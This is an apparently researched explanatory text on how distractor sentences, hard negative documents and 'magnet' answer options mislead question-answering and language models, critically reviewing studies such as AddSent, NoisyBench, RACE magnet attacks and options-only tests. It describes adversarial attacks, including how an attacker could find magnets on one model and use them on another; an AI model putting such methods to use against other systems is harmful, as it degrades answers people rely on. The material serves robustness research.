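Jia and Liang next tried adversarial training. Paying people to correct a distractor for every training question would have cost too much, so they used the raw sentences from the first three steps. They trained a BiDAF model from scratch on the original and altered paragraphs.

They also built a modified attack, AddSentMod, to find out what the model had learned. It puts the distractor at the beginning of the paragraph instead of the end and uses different fake answers, replacing a person's name with "Charles Babbage" rather than "Jeff Dean".

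| Test paragraphs | F1, ordinary training | F1, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The retrained model did almost as badly as the original on AddSentMod, though people would find it no harder than AddSent. The apparent fix in the first two rows, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary paragraphs, was therefore a narrow one. Jia and Liang conclude that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers, so it could reject a final sentence about Central Park without detecting that the sentence concerned NBC.

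During training, ignoring the last sentence worked very well on the altered paragraphs, and a model doesn't need to learn the difference between ABC and NBC if an easier rule gives the same answers. AddSentMod changes both the added sentence's position and the fake answers, so the test doesn't show whether the model relied more on ignoring the last sentence or on rejecting fake answers it had seen in training.

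A high score on AddSent after training on AddSent is therefore weak evidence of robustness. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) reports that ELECTRA-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, answered 68.9% of AddSent questions exactly right before training that included AddSent examples and 88.4% after. The paper, a course project, reports no test with the added sentence in a different position.

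### The same question for reasoning models

Large language models write their answers freely instead of marking words in a paragraph, and many work through a problem before answering. They could in principle compare a distractor with the question and set it aside, but some failed to do so. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) tested questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. On this test, which GPT-4 had helped produce, four misleading paragraphs lowered its F1 score by 14 points.

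*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, NoisyBench. It gives seven models the questions from eleven existing datasets in four forms: alone, with random documents, with an unrelated chat history, and with "hard negatives", which are distractors that resemble the question but don't help to answer it. The table shows the results for MuSiQue, another set of questions that require several facts.

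| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 69.4 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.0 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0 | 68.0 | 60.4 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 47.2 | 8.1 |

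Random documents barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, but hard distractors more than halved it. This looks very much like the effect of AddSent. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't fit this pattern because hard distractors hurt its score only slightly more than random documents did. These models therefore differed widely in how much a distractor's resemblance to the question misled them.

Lee and colleagues grouped distractors by similarity to the question and found that as similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer chains of reasoning. They also gave a small Qwen model simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant additions, such as the probability that a cat weighs 325 grams. The model's attention heads gave more weight to the additions when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is consistent with distractors causing the errors, but a model that already has difficulty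 with a problem might also attend to more of the text.

The paper's largest figure, a loss of about 80%, is the drop in the smallest DeepSeek model's average over the eleven datasets, from 32.4 to 6.3. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. This model scored 0.8 on one tool-use task, which alone keeps the harmonic mean of eleven scores below 8.8. The ordinary average of the same scores fell less, from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45%.

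### How NoisyBench checked its distractors

A distractor that changes the correct answer or makes the question unanswerable would make a model look worse than it is. To guard against this, AddSent required three people to approve every added sentence, while NoisyBench relied on a language model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the hard distractors after being prompted for a long document that would make the problem harder without changing the answer. A language model then checked whether each distractor was consistent with the question and whether it contained or implied the correct answer. These two checks removed 2.7% of the samples, leaving 2,766. Lee and colleagues do not describe any human checks.

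The two filtering prompts also fit the task poorly, because their wording suits a multiple-choice test. Both use the term "incorrect option" for the distractor, and one has the judge check whether it belongs to the same category as the correct answer, for example whether both are dates. But these distractors are documents, which average more than 12,000 tokens on most of the datasets. It is unclear how a judge should decide whether such a document is the same kind of thing as a date.

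The source of the MuSiQue distractors is also uncertain. Lee and colleagues write in the main text that they generated the hard distractors with a language model, but in the appendix that they used the ones already included in the benchmark for MuSiQue and two similar datasets. The appendix is more specific and probably right. If so, the fall from 87.3 to 37.4 reflects the effect of MuSiQue's own misleading paragraphs, not of text that a model wrote to confuse other models.

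Qwen3-30B's scores are another reason for caution, because they differ between two parts of the paper. With hard distractors and no extra training, it scores 22.2 on MuSiQue in the main results but 46.5 in the results on training. On MultihopRAG, which also asks for facts from several documents, it scores 28.0 and 61.0. Lee and colleagues don't explain the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears only in the main results, so nothing in the paper confirms its score of 37.4. The loss may be real, but the experiment needs to be repeated independently to confirm its size.

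### A reward for finding the right source

Lee and colleagues tried several remedies. Better prompts made little difference, and training the models to imitate good answers usually made them worse. Reinforcement learning helped more, but its usual form rewards a model for a correct final answer, which the model can reach from memory or by luck without separating the useful text from the rest.

They therefore added a second reward, called RARE (rationale-aware reward). The model has to copy or paraphrase the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning, and it earns the reward only if a judge model finds that this matches the text that actually helps. If the ABC question were a training example, the model would earn nothing for quoting the sentence about Central Park, even if it then answered correctly.

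The table shows scores with hard distractors before training, after training with the answer reward alone, and after training with both rewards.

| Model | Dataset | Before | Answer reward | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | All eleven | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | MuSiQue | 17.5 | 22.4 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | All eleven | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MuSiQue | 8.1 | 34.3 | 30.3 |
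| Qwen3-30B | All eleven | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | MuSiQue | 46.5 | 50.3 | 51.9 |

RARE raises the average score of all three models by about two points over the answer reward alone, but it lowers the score of two of them on MuSiQue.

Jia and Liang's retraining test suggests why the MuSiQue results matter most. Lee and colleagues generated the hard distractors for training by the same procedure as those for most of the test, so a model could gain by learning what such documents look like. They checked that the two sets shared no questions or distractors, but this may not be enough, because Jia and Liang's retrained model also saw new sentences at test time and had still learned the attack's patterns. If MuSiQue's distractors come from the benchmark itself, they are a better test of whether the skill carries over. All three models improved on MuSiQue, though Qwen3-4B gained only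 three points with both rewards, and most of the gain for the two smaller models came from rewarding correct answers.

### Does the extra length do the damage?

Adding a distractor also makes the input longer, and length alone can lower accuracy. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) inserted blank space, which has no meaning that could mislead a model, between the evidence and the question or before both. Accuracy still fell on most tasks, though less for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 than for smaller open models. Length may therefore explain part of the harm caused by NoisyBench's random documents. It doesn't explain the gap between random and hard distractors for Gemini 2.5 Pro, since the random documents were long too.

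In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) hid one useful passage among distractors in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, then varied the mix of distractors while holding the length fixed. Hard distractors were Wikipedia passages on the topic of the question that didn't contain the answer, and the rest were filler or random passages. As the share of hard distractors rose from zero, accuracy usually fell steeply, then levelled off. For one Qwen model, 58% of the total loss in accuracy came from the first 10% of hard distractors, compared with the 10% expected from a steady decline.

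Their explanation comes from the way attention works. A model gives each token a score, takes the exponential of the score, and divides by the total so that the weights add up to 1. Let p be the share of hard distractors. The attention that reaches the useful passage is then roughly

A(p) = 1 / [1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c],

where a is the pull that the weaker distractors would have if they filled all the available space, b is the same for hard distractors, and c is the pull of the instructions and the question. Because of the exponential, a modest difference in scores makes b much larger than a. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gao, Chen and Huang measured a ratio b/a of about 340, on average, in the attention heads that find relevant text.

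With p = 0.1, the hard distractors contribute 0.1 × 340 = 34 to the competition for attention and the weaker ones contribute 0.9, so the hard distractors make up 97% of it. If the 1 and c are small enough to ignore, the useful passage gets 1/34.9 of the attention it had without any hard distractors. Replacing all the remaining filler with hard distractors would lower that to 1/340, so most of the fall has already happened at p = 0.1. Accuracy declines less abruptly than this, so attention explains the shape of the curve better than the size of the drop.

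The "first drop" is about a hundred passages. Each passage has 100 to 150 tokens, so an input of 128,000 tokens holds about a thousand of them, and the first drop is 10% of those. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one misleading passage can cause errors on a long input, as one added sentence did on a SQuAD paragraph.

Removing some of the distractors may help less than expected. Gao, Chen and Huang shortened inputs from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens by removing either hard distractors or random ones. Accuracy improved about equally both ways, so the gain came from the shorter input. Removing hard distractors worked better only when almost none were left. The study used open models of up to 80 billion parameters, but the removal tests used only two of the smaller ones.

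### Tests of newer models

NoisyBench's results cover models from 2025. Several later studies test newer ones, but with different distractors and mostly with much smaller losses.

Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, asked models 270 questions about long documents such as reports and product manuals. They gave each model the right document alone or with two or four distractors. The hard distractors were real documents on the same topic, which they found by searching, filtered with a language model and checked by hand. The random distractors were hard distractors from other questions, so both kinds were about the same length.

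| Model | Right document only | Two random | Two hard | Four random | Four hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.8% | 70.7% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 72.6% | 73.3% | 70.7% | 68.2% |

The largest difference between hard and random distractors is 4.1 percentage points, or 11 questions out of 270, for gpt-5-mini with four documents. The difference for gpt-5-mini is statistically significant when Luo and colleagues combine the two-document and four-document results. For the other two models, the difference changes direction between two documents and four, so the results don't show that distractors on a similar topic harm them more than random ones.

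Results on logic problems are similar. *QMFOL* (2026) added up to 20 distractors to each of 576 problems. Accuracy fell from 98.09% to 96.35% for GPT-5.4 (from 11 errors to 21) and from 99.65% to 98.78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (from two errors to seven). A Claude model, listed as Claude-S-4-6, fell further, from 85.94% to 76.56%. A few answers changed from wrong to right with the distractors added, which suggests that some of the changes are due to chance.

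In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) removed distractors instead of adding them. One test scattered a few simple facts about who went where through the text of old books. Cutting the input to a quarter of its length while keeping every fact raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 19.6% to 27.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 32.5% to 42.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gained less than two points each. The removed text was unrelated to the questions, so it was closer to NoisyBench's random documents than to its hard distractors. The gains may come from the shorter input.

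Newer models may still be misled by sentences like AddSent's, which imitate the question's wording and offer a false answer of the right type. The distractors in *MUDDLE* share a topic with the question, but nobody wrote them to do either of those things. Running Gemini 2.5 Pro on the *MUDDLE* documents, and the newer models on NoisyBench's version of MuSiQue, would show how much of the contrast comes from the models and how much from the distractors.

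## Why do models choose answer options unrelated to the question?

In a multiple-choice test, a model may choose an answer that has nothing to do with the question or the passage. In *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Lin, Zou and Ding (2021) give the example of a question about quantum computing where one of the options is "misfortune may be an actual blessing". They use the term "magnet option" for an irrelevant option that a model often selects.

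They looked for magnet options in RACE, a collection of nearly 100,000 questions about some 28,000 passages. The questions come from English exams for Chinese middle and high school students, and each has four options.

### Scoring one option at a time

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned three related models (BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa) on RACE, each in a smaller "base" version and a "large" one. Each model reads the passage, the question and one of the four options, without seeing the other three, and produces a single score, S, for that option. After scoring all four, it chooses the option with the highest score.

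The model therefore can't compare the options, and its input doesn't include an option's letter or position in the list. It scores "All of the above" without access to the other options.

Separate scoring also makes it easy to test extra options. Lin and colleagues took an option aₖ from some other passage, scored it with each of N questions, and counted how often it beat all four original options. The result is its interference score:

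Tₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ Tᵢₖ, where Tᵢₖ = 1 if S(aₖ) > maxⱼ S(oᵢⱼ), and 0 otherwise.

Here oᵢⱼ is the j-th original option of question i. The score S(aₖ) can differ from one question to the next, because the model reads aₖ together with that question and its passage. In the following invented example, there are four questions and two irrelevant options:

| Question | Best original option | "All of the above" | "It rained on Tuesday" |
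|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 3.0 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 2.9 | −0.5 |

The model chooses "All of the above" on questions 1, 3 and 4, so that option's interference score is 0.75. It chooses "It rained on Tuesday" only on question 3, which gives a score of 0.25. Every irrelevant option would score 0 with a model that understood the passages, and about 0.2 with one that guessed at random among the five options. If a model made mistakes without favouring any particular text, all irrelevant options would have similar scores.

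### Screening 8,372 options

Lin and colleagues collected all 8,372 options from 2,093 RACE questions, about half from the training set and half from the test set. Trying each option on the whole test set would have taken too much computing, so they used 346 questions, which still meant about 2.9 million scores per model.

Models chose most of the options at least once. The few that reached interference scores of around 0.8 all combined other options, as "all the above" does. Some ordinary statements also scored well. "The passage doesn't tell us the end of the story of the movie" averaged about 0.34, although the passages it was tested with were about other things.

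Options from the training set generally interfered no more than options from the test set. If memorized correct answers had caused the interference, the training options should have interfered more. Only BERT-large and ALBERT-large showed such a difference, and only over part of the range.

Lin and colleagues picked 20 of the highest-scoring options for further tests, including only three that combine other options. Eight of the remaining 17 contain a negation, such as "Not all of it can be avoided", and several are morals, such as "one good turn deserves another". Perhaps cautious statements and morals are often correct in English exams, but Lin and colleagues didn't test this. One magnet, "introduce the topic of the passage", could be the right answer to a question about an opening paragraph. The selection rules excluded options written for the same passage and exact copies of an original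 option, but not options that happened to answer the question correctly.

### Replacing one wrong option

The attack replaces one wrong option with a magnet and leaves the passage, the question and the right answer unchanged. The table shows accuracy on the RACE test set with two magnets. Random guessing would give 25%.

| Model | No attack | "A, B and C" | The sentence about the movie |
|---|---|---|---|
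| BERT-base | 61.4% | 9.4% | 38.1% |
| BERT-large | 68.1% | 16.7% | 52.4% |
| ALBERT-base | 68.3% | 21.7% | 33.4% |
| ALBERT-large | 75.2% | 6.4% | 50.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 73.8% | 16.6% | 65.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.6% | 29.7% | 79.8% |

The option "A, B and C" lowers accuracy below chance for five of the six models and almost to chance for the best one. The sentence about the movie lowers accuracy much less, especially for RoBERTa-large, which loses only 4.8 points. The paper's claim that accuracy falls to chance therefore depends on options that combine other options.

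Calling "A, B and C" irrelevant is also questionable, because whether it is true depends on the other options. A person can reject it by noticing that at least one of them is wrong. These models can't, because they score each option without access to the others, so they can at best learn how often such an option is right. If combined options were right 60% of the time they appeared in an exam, compared with 25% for options in general, a model that gave them high scores would do well on the exam and badly under the attack, where they are always wrong. Lin and colleagues don't report how often combined options are right in RACE, so this explanation remains a guess.

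*Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) describes a similar "umbrella term" strategy, in which test-takers choose the option that covers all the answers they know to be correct. But this strategy requires them to read the other options.

More recent models can read all the options together, and they don't favour every option that refers to the others. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 language models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. When "None of the above" replaced a wrong option, the models' scores stayed close to normal. When it replaced the right answer, and so became the right answer itself, accuracy typically fell by 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. The models were too reluctant to choose "None of the above", whereas a magnet is an option that models choose too readily.

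A model may also choose an option because it shares words with the passage. *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaced wrong options with scrambled sentences from the passage, such as "'s work . is very He after a tired often day". On MCScript, a set of two-option questions about everyday activities, BERT's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 14.5%, so it chose the scrambled option about six times out of seven. These options depend on a particular passage, whereas a magnet works on many passages without sharing their words.

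### The test on people

Lin and colleagues asked 20 people to answer 20 questions online. Ten questions were unaltered, and in each of the other ten, a magnet replaced a wrong option. Four of the ten magnets combined other options. People answered 90% of the unaltered questions and 94% of the altered ones correctly, so the magnets didn't appear to confuse them.

The two figures come from different questions, and each is based on only 200 answers. The gap is 20 errors versus 12, which could easily be due to ten slightly harder questions. The altered questions may also have been easier because each had one fewer plausible wrong answer. And people saw the options side by side, so the test doesn't show how they would rate "A and B" without seeing A or B. The result is most convincing for ordinary statements like the one about the movie, which a reader can rule out from the passage alone.

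### Where the preferences come from

Different models tended to prefer the same irrelevant options. The correlation between two models' interference scores averaged about 0.76 and was usually highest for models of the same design. An attacker could therefore find magnets using their own model and use them against another, without querying the target to find them. An attacker without such a model could still find magnets by adding a fifth option and checking whether the target chose it, which requires only the target's answers.

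All six models were trained on the same RACE questions, which could explain their similar preferences. To test this, Lin and colleagues compared each base model at different stages of training, using 1,000 random options. The models' preferences before fine-tuning had almost no correlation with their preferences afterward (between −0.02 and −0.01). Training only the final layer, which turns the model's internal representation into a score, raised the correlation to 0.07 for BERT, 0.09 for RoBERTa and 0.23 for ALBERT.

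They conclude that fine-tuning replaced the earlier biases with new ones. The first comparison is weak evidence, because an untrained scoring layer produces more or less arbitrary scores. The second is more informative, because that layer had been trained on RACE while the rest of the model hadn't, and the preferences still looked very different from the final ones. Most of the bias seems to come from what the whole model learned on RACE.

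Few irrelevant options were magnets. The fully fine-tuned base models chose a randomly selected irrelevant option only 6% to 7% of the time.

### Retraining with 400 magnets

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues retrained the base models with a fifth option added to each training question. This option was always wrong and was drawn at random from the 400 options with the highest interference scores.

| Model after retraining | No attack | "A, B and C" | The sentence about the movie |
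|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 60.1% | 57.6% | 67.0% |
| ALBERT-base | 68.9% | 68.1% | 74.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 72.3% | 72.5% | 77.8% |

All three models now do better with the movie sentence among the options than without it, because the attack replaces a wrong answer that might have fooled the model with one it has learned to reject, effectively leaving three options.

The size of the gain fits this explanation. The retrained BERT gets 39.9% of ordinary questions wrong. If the attack removes a wrong option at random, then in a third of those cases, or 13.3% of all questions, it removes the option BERT had chosen. BERT then picks its second choice. If that is right half the time, accuracy rises by 6.7 points to 66.8%, close to the observed 67.0%. The same calculation gives 74.1% for ALBERT and 76.9% for RoBERTa.

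Accuracy under attack therefore makes the retrained models look more robust than they are. BERT scores 57.6% with "A, B and C", close to its 60.1% on ordinary questions, but a model unaffected by the magnet would have scored about 67%. "A, B and C" still lowers the accuracy of all three models by 5 to 9 points compared with the movie sentence.

Both magnets in the table were also among the highest-scoring options, so retraining had almost certainly included them as wrong answers. For a better test, Lin and colleagues checked the next 600 options in their ranking, which they hadn't used for retraining, and found that the interference scores of those options had fallen too. Training with strong magnets also worked better than training with options the models had rarely chosen.

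The models may have become less accurate on questions where "all of the above" is the correct answer. They still process each option without access to the others, so the extra training examples can only make them less likely to choose this phrase. Accuracy on the ordinary test set hardly changed, but the paper doesn't give separate results for questions where a combined option is correct.

### Answering without the question

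A model can learn to prefer some options regardless of the question only if right and wrong options differ systematically. Researchers can look for such differences by training or prompting a model with the options alone, one form of partial-input test.

Si and colleagues trained BERT-large on the options without the passage or the question, and then tested it on complete questions.

| Dataset | Chance | Trained on options only | Trained on everything |
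|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, middle school | 25.0% | 41.9% | 75.6% |
| RACE, high school | 25.0% | 45.3% | 64.7% |
| DREAM (dialogues) | 33.3% | 41.5% | 62.8% |
| MCScript | 50.0% | 72.5% | 87.7% |

On the high-school questions, BERT trained on the options alone kept about half of its advantage over guessing. Always choosing the longest option scores only 29% on RACE, so length isn't the main clue. BERT's results don't directly measure how much it can learn from the options, because the test included the text missing from training, which BERT hadn't learned to use.

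Models do even better when they see the question along with the options. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) reports 59.4% accuracy without the passage, compared with 86.8% with it, on an extended version of RACE. Some of the accuracy without the passage comes from general knowledge, which a reader would also bring to the exam. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022) attributes part of it to low-quality wrong options. *EMBRACE* (2023) also cites a finding by Berzak and colleagues that people unanimously judged 18% of RACE questions to have no unique right answer.

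Large language models can find clues in the answer options without being trained on them. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models a few solved examples and then the four options of a new question, without the question. They used three datasets: MMLU, the school science questions of ARC, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model did better than always choosing the most common answer letter. The highest accuracy, 58.5%, was on HellaSwag, where people wrote the right endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed the answer.

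They then tested three explanations, one of which was that the models had memorised the answers. In one check, they gave a model the question with four identical copies of the right answer, so only a model that remembered the correct letter could do better than guessing. None of their checks found strong evidence of memorisation.

Models might also favour certain options regardless of the others, as the RACE models do with magnets. To test this, the researchers showed each option separately and asked whether it was correct. A model that accepted the right option and one wrong one scored 1/2, the chance of picking the right one by guessing between the two. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, so they were also using relations between the options. For example, if three answers to a sum are odd and one is even, a model might choose the even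 one. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with the options shown separately, which suggests that preferences for individual options mattered more there.

The last possibility was that a model infers the hidden question from the options. When Balepur and colleagues asked the models to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it, they were roughly as accurate as when they chose from the options directly. The researchers examined 43 cases where LLaMA-2 had written an answerable question and chosen the right option, and in 42% of them its question meant the same as the hidden one.

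Machine-written wrong options may make the problem worse. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is only 10% because the list is expanded to ten options with extra wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. Without fine-tuning, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro. The fine-tuned model also scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag selected partly to avoid clues in the options. Chandak and colleagues add that a model doesn't necessarily use these clues when it can see the question.

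### Reasoning models and hidden questions

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the options-only test on 12 newer models, with and without written reasoning before the answer. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy on complete questions in 25 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, but in only 15 when the question was hidden. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason for longer helped only slightly.

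*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) found a sharper contrast, with the weakest reasoning model outscoring the best non-reasoning one when given only the options. Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance. But this compares different models, so the reasoning models may have scored higher because they had more knowledge. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger's comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better because it turns reasoning on and off in the same model.

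The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how they choose, but it isn't a reliable record of what caused an answer, and the researchers treat it only as soft evidence. In 180 samples from ARC, models sometimes used superficial clues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the question. When a model guessed a question and answered correctly, its guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly.

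A bad clue can lead a model to the right answer. In one example, the hidden question was what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because everything else belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, it chose the glass bottle.

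These strategies differ from being drawn to a magnet. A model that infers the hidden question uses the options as evidence about that question, and it would probably ignore a sentence about the end of a movie. A model's high options-only score therefore doesn't mean that magnets will work on it.

### Preferences for letters and positions

A language model that sees a labelled list may also prefer a letter or a position, whatever the option there says. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found such preferences in 20 models. In one test, they moved every right answer on MMLU to the same letter:

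| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

LLaMA-30B tends to choose option A, and Falcon tends to choose option D. When the correct answers are all placed at A, LLaMA-30B appears better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, although it scores 14 points lower with the options in their original order.

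The letter A normally labels the first option, so a preference for A could be for the letter or the position. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C, and by removing them. They measured the bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across questions grouped by the letter of the right answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so the model's preference was mostly for letters. Other models, including LLaMA-30B, still clearly preferred certain positions when the letters were removed.

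*PageRecall* (2026) describes how such a bias can go unnoticed. A system for answering questions about scientific papers got an unremarkable 84% of 50 questions right, but it had answered D 22 times, nearly twice the 12 or 13 expected if right answers were evenly spread. However, it made only eight mistakes, so at least 14 of its D answers were correct, and the bias must be smaller than the count suggests. Asking each question with the options in three different orders and taking a majority vote raised accuracy on a separate set from 85.4% to 90.2%, but only two answers changed.

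An average can hide these effects too. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested the model on questions about social bias in which one of three options was "unknown". The model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when it came first and a little over 95% when it came second or third. Reordering the options barely changed the overall rate, but reordering alone made the model switch between "unknown" and a definite answer on 7.8% of the questions.

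### Telling a habit from a clue

A model that habitually chooses the same answer position can also appear to succeed on an options-only test. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) started with 11,990 questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone, which left 8,128. He then gave other models only the options.

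We can calculate the accuracy a model would get from its position habit alone by multiplying how often it picks each position by how often the right answer is there, then adding the results. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92% of the time, C 7% and D 1%. The right answer was at A in 29.0% of the questions, at C in 24.1% and at D in 22.3%. Its habit alone would therefore give an accuracy of 0.92 × 29.0 + 0.07 × 24.1 + 0.01 × 22.3, or about 28.6%. Ovcharov's figure, calculated without rounding the inputs, is 28.7%, almost exactly what the model scored.

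| Model | Accuracy without the question | Expected from habit | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |

The stronger models were using the content of the options. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and the options include performing "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions". Only the first matches Ukraine's Civil Code, so a model that knows the code can reject the second without seeing the question. Options such as "i and iii" or "ii and iv", which only refer to statements in the question, give no such clue. On LEXam, another legal test, all the four-option questions have options of this kind, and models scored at chance.

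Ovcharov also moved the right answer to each position in turn. If a model ignored the content of the options, its accuracy in each position would equal how often it chose that position, so the four accuracies would add up to 100%. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy ranged from 12.2% with the right answer first to 65.0% with it last, which shows a strong preference for the last position. Its total was 142.7%, so it was also using the content. GPT-5.6 had almost no preference for any position, and its total was 200.9%.

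Changing the labels from Latin letters to Cyrillic letters or digits hardly affected how often Sonnet chose the first option. Ovcharov regards this as evidence against Zheng and colleagues' explanation that models prefer particular letters. But the digit "1" still marks the first option, so relabelling is a weaker test than removing the labels.

Rotating the options through every position and averaging the results cancels out a simple preference for certain positions. It wouldn't help against a magnet option, because the wording that attracts the model stays the same in every position.

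## When does a successful attack show that a model relies on a shortcut?

A magnet option can make a model get an exam question wrong, but few ordinary exam questions contain one, so the error doesn't show how the model answers the rest. "The model relies on a shortcut" can mean that the dataset contains a cue, that the model can use the cue, or that it did use the cue on ordinary inputs. Each claim needs separate evidence. In the Enron emails, most unknown tokens were in spam, so the dataset contains a cue. Misspelling words in legitimate mail could get it classified as spam, which suggests that the filter can use the cue. But the filter may have caught most ordinary spam in another way, such as by the names of the products on sale.

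A successful attack is mainly evidence about which cues a model can use. It doesn't measure anything in the training data, and the texts it alters are no longer ordinary. The error may also have causes other than a shortcut. The altered input may be unfamiliar, like the strings of random words that AddAny put into Wikipedia paragraphs. The altered text may be ambiguous, as when TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" and the new label was arguably right. Or the attack may have introduced the cue. An email without misspellings contains few unknown tokens until the attacker adds some, so the error shows how the filter reacts to those tokens, not why it let the original through.

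### Counting words and labels

Much of the work on these questions uses SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. The first sentence of each pair, the premise, is a photo caption. A model has to decide whether the second, the hypothesis, is true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Crowd workers read a caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for words that give the label away. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

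PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))].

The table below counts how many hypotheses under each label contain each word, in an invented dataset with 1,000 hypotheses per label. The last two columns give the PMI with contradiction, using natural logarithms.

| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | PMI | PMI, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | 10 | 20 | 90 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
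| outdoors | 60 | 20 | 20 | −0.51 | −0.11 |
| man | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| zebra | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.10 | 0.01 |

"Sleeping" occurs in 120 of the 3,000 hypotheses, so p(word) is 0.04. It occurs in 90 contradictions, so p(word, label) is 0.03. Since p(label) is 1/3, the PMI is log(0.03/0.0133) = log 2.25, or 0.81. "Zebra" scores even higher, but only because it appears twice and both happened to be in contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues therefore add 100 to every count before calculating PMI. "Sleeping" then has 190 contradictions out of 420, while "zebra" has 102 out of 302, or about a third.

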